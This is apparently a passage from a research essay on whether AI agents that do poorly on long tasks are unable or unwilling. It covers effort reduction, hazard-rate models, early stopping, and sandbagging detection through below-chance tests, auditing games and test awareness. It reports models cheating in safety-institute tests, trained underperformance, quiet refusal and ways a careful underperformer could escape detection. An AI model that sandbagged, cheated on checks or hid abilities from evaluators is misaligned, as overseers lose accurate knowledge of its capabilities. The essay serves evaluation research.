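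Models may do less in larger tasks for reasons other than the difficulty of combining the parts. The best evidence for this comes from unrelated questions, which don't need combining. In *On the Fragility of Tasks under Composition*, Li, Brockmoeller and colleagues (2026) selected questions that a model had answered correctly in all three attempts, then put several in the same prompt. Claude Opus 5's accuracy on each question fell by about 7 percentage points when the prompt contained ten graduate-level science questions.

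The researchers also measured how much reasoning several openly available models spent on each question. With $k$ questions in a prompt, the amount of reasoning per question, as a share of what the model used when it answered that question alone, was roughly

$$r(k) = k^{m}$$

where the median value of $m$ was −0.54. By this formula, a model spends about 29% as much reasoning on each of ten questions as it would on one alone. Easy and hard questions lost about the same share, but accuracy fell most on questions that normally needed long reasoning. The easy ones apparently got more reasoning than they needed when asked alone.

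Answering ten separate questions takes little skill beyond answering each one, so these results make it less likely that poor combining explains the whole shortfall in the block tasks. The results don't show that the models were reluctant to work, and Li and colleagues say they don't know what causes the reduction.

### Long contexts can reduce both effort and quality

A larger task also fills more of the context window, and models often do worse with long contexts. To test this explanation, Everitt and colleagues led the Gemini models through the parts of a task in a single conversation. The model measured the blocks one at a time and could then build. The context was at least as long as in the ordinary task, but the models generally did better. Gemini 1.5 Flash was an exception in some versions, and the researchers didn't test the GPT or Claude models this way.

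This is good evidence that length alone does not explain the shortfall. But the procedure also gave each measurement its own instruction, so the model didn't have to divide its work between the blocks and the towers. It may have done better because it could no longer skimp on measuring, or because it planned badly and no longer had to plan.

Later work makes it harder to treat long contexts and low effort as rival explanations. *Reasoning Shift* (Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev, 2026) tested models on the same problems alone and after long, irrelevant passages from Shakespeare. On olympiad mathematics, adding the passages cut the average reasoning of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b from 24,180 tokens to 11,876 and its accuracy from 73.8% to 64.0%. Asking for maximum effort lengthened its reasoning by about 14% in both conditions, so the gap remained.

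The researchers then tested whether the extra text affected when a model stopped. They took nearly finished reasoning, removed the last 64 tokens and had Qwen3-32B write 64 new ones. It ended its reasoning in 46% of cases with 16,000 tokens of irrelevant text in the prompt and in 21% without it. The earlier reasoning was identical in both conditions, so the irrelevant text made the model stop sooner.

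Long contexts also seem to lower the quality of the work. Rodionov and colleagues trained a small model to reason at nearly its normal length despite irrelevant text. Adding the text still reduced its accuracy by 1.6 to 6.3 percentage points, compared with 2.3 to 5.4 before the training. A low goal-directedness score on a long task could therefore reflect less work, poorer work or both.

### Models may not try fully on the subtasks either

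The estimated score at full ability will be too low if the model also holds back when researchers test the parts of the task. Everitt and colleagues assume that small tasks need less goal-directedness than large ones. They argue that their results support this assumption, because otherwise the models would have appeared fully goal-directed, or context length would have explained the shortfall.

This reply supports the idea that effort falls as a task grows, but it doesn't show that models make a full effort on small tasks. The researchers use the number of readings in the single-block task as another measure of goal-directedness, so they can't also assume that every model uses its full ability on that task. In one published run, Claude 3.7 Sonnet stopped after five readings, which leaves a typical error of about 4.5% of the block's height. Fifty readings would have reduced the error to about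 1.4%.

If models hold back on the subtasks, the measure makes them look more goal-directed than they are. Suppose the weaker agent, which scored 14, had also held back on the subtasks and could have scored 18. Its true goal-directedness would be $(14-12)/(18-12) = 0.33$, not the measured 1. An agent that held back equally on the subtasks and the full task could also have a measured goal-directedness of 1.

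The measure is therefore more useful for comparing a model's effort on small and large tasks than for finding its maximum ability. A low score is a reason to investigate, but a safety evaluator should find a high score reassuring only if changing the prompt, harness or training also fails to reveal more ability.

### The agent may be pursuing a different goal

Everitt and colleagues measure a model's effort towards the goal in its prompt. They acknowledge that developers may have trained models to keep answers short or finish promptly, which could conflict with measuring blocks carefully. They reply that people and animals also balance explicit goals against background ones, such as saving energy, and that it is still useful to know how motivated a model is to pursue the goal it was given. That is reasonable, but a low score then does not show whether the cause is an effort cost, a habit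 or another goal.

Distraction can also lower the score without saving any effort. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, had the model GPT-OSS-20B find its way across a grid. It picked up a useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. The researchers also probed the model's internal activity to estimate where it represented itself and its goal on the grid. Its moves were broadly consistent with these rough maps, so some wrong moves may have come from an inaccurate map rather than weak pursuit of the goal.

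Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, because the result depends on how precisely the observer defines the goal. They accept that taking ability into account, as Everitt and colleagues do, could solve some of the problems with earlier measures. An evaluator who sets the task has less trouble defining its goal, but the wording still matters. The two-tower instructions are to build towers of "roughly equal height" and to make the lower one as tall as possible. A model that gave more weight to "roughly" might reasonably settle for rough measurements.

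The block tasks also can't detect a model that works too much, because extra readings don't lower the score. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) proposes measuring tendencies separately from capabilities, on the grounds that more capability always helps, while a tendency can be too strong or too weak. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) develops tests based on this approach. In the block tasks, an evaluator could subtract a small amount from the score for each reading and tell the model about the deduction. A model that took fifty readings when five were enough would then score lower, as it should on a project where someone pays for the agent's time.

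## Experiments that separate unwillingness from inability

Agents fail more often on longer tasks, but so would an agent that always worked as hard as it could, if each hour of work carried some risk of a ruinous mistake. A lower success rate on longer tasks therefore isn't enough to show that an agent isn't trying.

### The risk of error alone

Suppose the risk is the same in every hour. The chance of completing a task that takes a person $t$ hours is then

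$$S(t) = 2^{-t/h}$$

where $h$ is the agent's half-life, the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. An agent with a half-life of one hour succeeds at 50% of one-hour tasks, 25% of two-hour tasks and 6% of four-hour tasks. This would happen if a task were a chain of steps and a mistake at any of them ruined the whole.

The philosopher Toby Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, says that this model, which he had proposed himself, fits METR's data reasonably well. But a reanalysis persuaded him that the risk probably falls as a task goes on. It added one parameter, $k$:

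$$S(t) = 2^{-(t/h)^k}$$

When $k$ is 1, the risk of failure stays constant during a task, and when $k$ is below 1, it falls. The estimates of $k$ were about 0.6 for most agents and 0.37 for people. With a half-life of one hour and $k = 0.6$, an agent succeeds at 35% of two-hour tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks.

The risk of failure may only appear to fall, because some tasks suit the agent better than others. Suppose the agent has a half-life of four hours on the half of tasks that suit it and 23 minutes on the rest. Overall, it succeeds on 50% of one-hour tasks, 37% of two-hour tasks and 25% of four-hour tasks. The risk within each task is constant, but it appears to fall because nearly all the successes at longer lengths come from the tasks that suit the agent. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves a general version of this. However precisely researchers measure the usual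 kind of success curve, it can't rule out a risk that rises within every task.

Repeated runs give more information. In the example, two runs of the same one-hour task would both succeed 37% of the time, compared with 25% if all one-hour tasks were equally hard. Zhao reanalysed METR's data using this kind of agreement between runs and found no evidence that the risk falls during a task. For some of the most capable models, it seemed to rise. The method assumes that the first hour of a long task is as hard as a one-hour task, which may not be true.

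None of these models includes a decision to give up, so the evaluator has to record stops separately from errors. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) offers a template. It estimates the chance $h_t$ that an agent ends an episode at step $t$, given that it is still going:

$$\ln\frac{h_t}{1-h_t} = \alpha_t + \beta x$$

Here $\alpha_t$ accounts for how far the run has got, and $x$ describes the experimental condition. If an agent is still going at the 20-step limit, the analysis records only that it had not stopped by then. An evaluator could look for an effort cost by letting $x$ be the amount of work left. A positive $\beta$ would mean that agents at the same step are more likely to stop when more work remains. The comparison should include only runs with no errors so far, since an error can also lead an agent to stop.

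Long tasks also differ from short ones in more than length. A ten-minute programming task may be one function with a test, while a week-long project involves deciding what is worth building. Some long tasks need specialised knowledge, and many require the agent to divide its time sensibly. A model trained mostly on short runs also has little experience of working for several hundred steps. An agent could fail for any of these reasons even at full effort.

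### Raising the stakes

If an agent weighs effort against reward, telling it that a task matters more should make it try harder. A higher score would suggest that it could have tried harder before. An unchanged score is harder to interpret, because the agent may already be doing its best, may be following a fixed habit, or may not respond to the kind of stakes the evaluator chose.

Cacioli (2026), in *Below-Chance Blindness*, told three small models that they were taking a high-stakes test and that their answers would be closely checked for errors. Accuracy changed by at most 2.2 percentage points in any of four subjects. But the models had to answer each question with a single letter and no reasoning, so they had little opportunity to do more work. A better test would use a task that allows extra work and check that the amount of work rises along with the score.

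A higher score can also come from cheating. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found widespread cheating in its cybersecurity tests. In one task that a configuration mistake had made impossible, a model ran code on an outside service to try to reach the institute's evaluation systems. Greater pressure to succeed might produce more cheating, so evaluators need to check how an agent earned its extra points.

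### Making an agent continue

The most direct test of an early stop is to tell the agent to carry on. If it then completes the task, it was able to, but the evaluator learns much less if it fails. Under the half-life model with $h$ at one hour, an agent that quits a four-hour task after one faultless hour would have only a 12.5% chance of completing the other three, even if it tried as hard as it could. The right comparison is with runs of the same model that got equally far and did not stop.

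An instruction to continue also implies that the work is unfinished, so an agent that wrongly thought it was done would resume, as would one that had stopped out of habit. Evaluators can distinguish the two by asking the agent what remains to be done before telling it to continue. They should also send the instruction to some agents whose work is complete, to measure how often it leads them to spoil a good result.

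Restarting an agent in a new conversation, which would have raised scores on AutoLab, tests whether the old context caused it to give up. If an agent gives up after a series of failures but works normally on the same remaining work in a new conversation, something in the old context was responsible, either the record of failures or just the length of the text. Notes that the agent saved for itself also count as context, as Schulz and Scheuber point out, so the evaluator has to remove them.

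Evaluators can also vary the harness, since GPT-5.6 Sol completed far more finance tasks after Liu and colleagues moved it to Codex. A new harness usually changes several things at once, so evaluators should start by changing only the rule for ending a run.

### Many attempts at the same task

An agent that succeeds once has shown that it can do the task, unless it cheated or was lucky. In *Capable but Unreliable*, Lee (2026) analysed 22 models that each attempted 108 tasks three times with tools such as calendars, spreadsheets and online shops. All three attempts failed in 65.0% of model-task pairs and succeeded in 12.5%. The results were mixed in the remaining 22.5%.

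Three failures are weak evidence of inability. An agent with a 10% chance of success on each attempt will fail three times in a row 73% of the time, and 20 times in a row 12% of the time. A mix of successes and failures is not evidence of unwillingness, because the model picks tokens partly at random, so its results can vary by chance.

Lee compared successful and failed runs of the same model on the same task. For each task, the study identified the tools that most successful runs used. Failed runs kept less closely to this set, but the difference was undetectable in the first half of the run and became clear only late on. One call to a tool outside the set raised the chance that the next would also be outside it by 22.7 percentage points. This looks more like an agent drifting off course than one deciding at the outset to do little. Stopping early could also produce the difference, because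 the agent would miss the tools that successful runs use near the end, but the difference remained after Lee controlled for run length.

Lee estimates that restarting runs three-quarters of the way through, for the third that are furthest off course, would raise their success rate by 8.8 points. Some agents may therefore stop early only because the run has gone wrong. Repeated attempts also can't identify an agent that holds back every time, because its record would look like that of an agent that can't do the task.

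### Splitting the task and lengthening it

An agent that can do each part of a task but not the whole may have put in less effort, though as with the block towers, poor planning or a long context could also be the cause. Li and colleagues found that models reason less about each question when several share a prompt. For a given model, mostly the same questions lost accuracy regardless of how many others were in the prompt (a correlation of 0.81), but the affected questions largely differed between models (0.24). When the researchers forced one model to cut its reasoning short, questions that normally needed long reasoning again lost the most accuracy. This supports the idea that shorter reasoning causes the errors, but it doesn't show that the model is reluctant to reason.

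Evaluators can also lengthen a task without making any step harder. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a list of words, each with a number. In each turn the researchers named one word, and the model had to add that word's number to a running total. Most models did the first step almost perfectly, but even the best model in this experiment, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs.

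The models' per-turn accuracy also fell as the task went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the record of earlier turns with invented ones. Even with a faultless record, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, so length itself did some harm. Accuracy fell further as the record contained more errors, but this effect disappeared in models that reasoned before they answered. The models that declined were still answering, only less accurately, though someone who saw only the scores could mistake this for learned helplessness.

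Zhao tested whether a longer task makes even its first steps harder. The model Qwen3-8B had to work through a chain of small calculations, each using the result of the one before. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when they were the whole task, and in 573 of 800 when they were the first half of a 48-step task.

An agent put off by a long job might do this. In a follow-up experiment, however, the model wrote more per step in the longer task (195 tokens, up from 144), which is the opposite of saving effort. Zhao also varied the length of the number lists in the prompt separately from the number of steps requested. Longer lists lowered success on the first 24 steps by 11.5 percentage points, even when the model had to do only those 24. Requesting 48 steps lowered it by a further 1.3 points, which could easily be chance. An effort cost should depend on the amount of work requested,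 so most of the drop must have another cause, such as the difficulty of finding the right number in a longer list.

Results for a second model, gpt-oss-20b, were less clear. With the same lists, requesting 96 steps instead of 48 lowered success on the first 48 by 11.4 points. The drop was 8.2 points when Zhao excluded runs with no readable answer. The two prompts also differed by a sentence, so the result is suggestive at best. Evaluators could make the same comparison in agent tasks by recording whether each run is still correct at fixed checkpoints.

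When Zhao gave Qwen3-8B the correct result of step 24 and set steps 25 to 48 as a new task, the model recovered its accuracy on those steps, so it evidently had the ability to do them. But supplying a correct starting point does part of the agent's job, because on a real project someone would first have to check the work up to that point.

### Demonstrations, forecasts and internal signals

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on chosen examples. If a handful of correct demonstrations greatly improves an agent's score, the agent probably had the ability already, since a few examples can teach it little. But the improvement doesn't show why the agent scored poorly before. Demonstrations of thorough work could overcome an effort cost, a stopping habit or a hidden objection. They can also help a model that was already trying, for example by showing it the required answer format.

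An evaluator could use fewer resources by asking the agent what score it would reach if it used its whole budget, and what score it expects to reach in practice. An agent with an effort cost might give a higher answer to the first question than to the second. These forecasts are useful only if the agent has predicted its results well on other tasks, and Schulz and Scheuber note that models predict their own behaviour poorly unless someone has trained them to do it. An agent that wanted to hide an ability could also forecast a low score.

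Asking models directly about their motives is no more reliable, and a confession needs as much checking as a denial. *Did you lie?* (2026) asked ordinary models 11 yes-or-no questions about sandbagging. Llama-3.1-8B falsely confessed on six and the larger Llama-3.3-70B on three, while three other models made no false confessions. One false confession was to having been trained to underperform strategically on certain tests.

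Researchers can also look for signs of holding back in a model's internal activity, using probes like those that predicted failing runs. A probe might respond to the amount of work left, earlier failures or the subject of the task, and each would point to a different cause. But a probe finds only a correlation, and it may respond to something unrelated that was common in the examples used to build it. The evidence would be stronger if suppressing the signal led the agent to do the missing work.

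### Scores that are too low

Clinical neuropsychologists have long dealt with patients who may not be trying. A low score on a memory test can come from a damaged memory, poor concentration on the day, refusal to take part or deliberate failure. Before interpreting the score, neuropsychologists use indicators that don't depend on it to judge performance validity, meaning whether the score reflects the ability the test measures.

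A recognition test with two options per question is one such indicator. A person who remembers nothing will guess, and should get about half the answers right. On 100 questions, the probability that a guesser gets 35 or fewer right is

$$P(X \le 35) = \sum_{i=0}^{35}\binom{100}{i}\left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{100} \approx 0.002$$

A score this low suggests that the person knew many of the answers and avoided them. About one in 570 people who guessed would also score this badly, so anyone who runs many tests still has to consider chance.

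Cacioli tried the idea on the same three models, using questions with ten options, where guessing would score 10%. He told the models to underperform deliberately and gave them 500 questions in each of four subjects. None scored significantly below 10% in any subject, and the lowest score was 15.6%. Two of the models mostly gave the same answers as without the instruction. The third, Llama-3-8B, changed its answers, mainly by choosing two letters from the middle of the list more often. In physics, its accuracy rose by 33 points on questions where one of those letters was correct.

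The two models that had mostly ignored the instruction to do badly could avoid correct answers when Cacioli asked for the least likely option, and one scored as low as 2.4%. So they had the knowledge to do badly, but the instruction did not lead them to use it. These models are small, and more capable ones might behave differently.

Even among people who are faking, scores below chance are rare, so clinicians combine several tests. A careful underperformer can avoid detection by staying above chance. An agent that could answer 95 questions out of 100 correctly might deliberately answer only 60 correctly, as an honest but weaker agent would. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) adds that a sophisticated model could in principle match the pattern of an honest failure as well as its score. The below-chance test also misses an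 agent that makes little effort, because careless answers move its score towards chance, not below it.

### Audits for sandbagging

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team secretly trained two models to underperform on certain tests and three to behave oddly without underperforming. A second team had to identify the underperforming ones. It spent 160 hours in total reading transcripts, trying different prompts and using probes, and classified one of the five models correctly. It wrongly suspected all three models that weren't underperforming and missed one of the two that were. When it was also allowed to train the models, it classified two of the five correctly. Random guessing would have got 2.5 right on average.

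The auditors could recover hidden ability by training a model on a single correct demonstration, which restored full performance in every underperforming model as long as the demonstration came from the same test. Some harmless models also improved, so the method was better at removing sandbagging than at detecting it, and Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers use it for removal. This may be enough for evaluators who want to learn what a model can do, because they can measure its ability without settling why it underperformed.

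AISI's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* reports on ten detection methods, none of which reliably showed the auditors whether a model was sandbagging. The models were trained directly to underperform and did not need to reason about it, so naturally occurring cases might be easier or harder to detect. The tests also had clear right answers, unlike most long agent tasks.

Sandbagging may still be uncommon in practice. *White Box Control at UK AISI* describes a search for overt signs of it in the institute's past test runs, across many models and tasks. The search found none, but it did find some soft refusals and some cases in which a model recognised that it was being tested. It would have missed sandbagging that left no visible signs.

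### When an agent recognises the test

A model that recognises a test may behave differently than it does in ordinary use. It might work more carefully than usual, so the evaluator underestimates how often users will get unfinished work. It might instead hide an ability that it expects people to restrict, and its score would then understate how dangerous it is.

Agents may also behave differently in these experiments because they suspect a test. A warning that a task is high-stakes, or a series of nearly identical jobs of different lengths, doesn't look much like normal work. If an agent does more after such a warning, it may be responding to the possibility of being tested rather than to the value of the task. Evaluators can check this by making the same change in a more realistic setting.

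*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated setting in which a model works as a research assistant inside an AI company. None of the four models tested could reliably tell it from real use. If an agent does as little in a setting like this as it does in an obvious test, awareness of being tested is probably not the reason. The drawback is that realistic tasks usually have more distractions and may be harder.

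*Evaluation Awareness*, by the policy research group IAPS, points out that much of what researchers know about sandbagging comes from models' written reasoning. It warns that competition may push developers towards designs without readable reasoning. It also says that outside evaluators lack the time and access for rigorous testing. Several of the experiments above need hundreds of runs or permission to train the model, so for now mainly developers can do them.

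### Combining the tests

The table shows the result to expect if only one explanation were true. It also includes a test that uses an equally hard task with a harmless subject, because quiet refusal is otherwise hard to identify. A cue is anything that triggers a stopping habit, such as a passing test or a finished draft.

| Test | Inability | Effort cost | Stopping habit | Helplessness | Quiet refusal |
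|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the stakes | No change | Does more | No change | Little change | Little change |
| Tell it to continue | Works on but gains little | Soon stops again | Gains, until the next cue | Soon stops again | Still avoids the disputed part |
| Change how the run ends | Little change | Does the minimum | Large gain | Does the minimum | Still avoids the disputed part |
| Make many fresh attempts | Nearly all fail | Stops sooner when more work is left | Stops at the same cue | Starts normally each time | Avoids the same part each time |
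| Split the task | Some parts still fail | Completes short parts | Completes short parts | Completes parts that start afresh | Leaves the disputed part |
| Add steps of equal difficulty | More errors, equal work per step | Less work per step, or an earlier stop | Stops at the same cue | Stops once failures build up | No change |
| Train on a few demonstrations | Small gain | Possible large gain | Possible large gain | Possible large gain | Possible large gain |
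| Compare forecasts with results | Falls short even at full effort | Could do more than it expects to do | Expects to finish, then stops | Expects to fail even at easy work | May understate its ability |
| Read internal signals | No sign of holding back | Signal follows the work left | Signal follows the cue | Signal follows past failures | Signal follows the subject |
| Use a harmless subject | No change | No change | No change | No change | Works normally |

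The helplessness column assumes that failures earlier in the run caused the helplessness. If training caused it, a fresh start would not help. An agent can also have more than one of these problems, in which case its results will not match any single column.

In one *SkillHorizon* run, GPT-5.6 Sol handed in 11 of 81 pages with about 90% of its tool calls unused. Inability is a poor explanation for why it stopped, because it had just published 11 pages, though later pages may have been harder. Quiet refusal is also unlikely, since the missing pages were ordinary business documents like the finished ones. The log would show whether the agent failed repeatedly just before stopping. If it didn't, the main remaining explanations are an effort cost, a habit of stopping early and a mistaken belief that the job was done.

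The evaluator should first ask a copy of the agent, taken from the point where it stopped, how many pages the task requires and how many exist. If the copy answers correctly, the agent had the information it needed, although it may not have checked before stopping. The evaluator should then tell the copy to continue. If it publishes the other 70 pages without further prompting, it was able to do them, and a high effort cost becomes less likely. If it stops again after another dozen, an effort cost and a habit both remain possible explanations.

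New runs with 20, 40 and 81 pages would help to show whether the agent habitually stops after a fixed amount of work or weighs the size of the whole job. If it stops out of habit, it should quit near the eleventh page every time, but if it weighs the whole job, it might complete 20 pages and abandon 81 almost at once. Making each page longer to write without adding tool calls would be a further check, since only an agent that responds to effort should then stop after fewer pages.

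Finally, the evaluator could tell the agent that a customer needs the complete set. If the agent then finishes all 81 pages, an effort cost is the best remaining explanation, provided the agent already knew that 11 were not enough.
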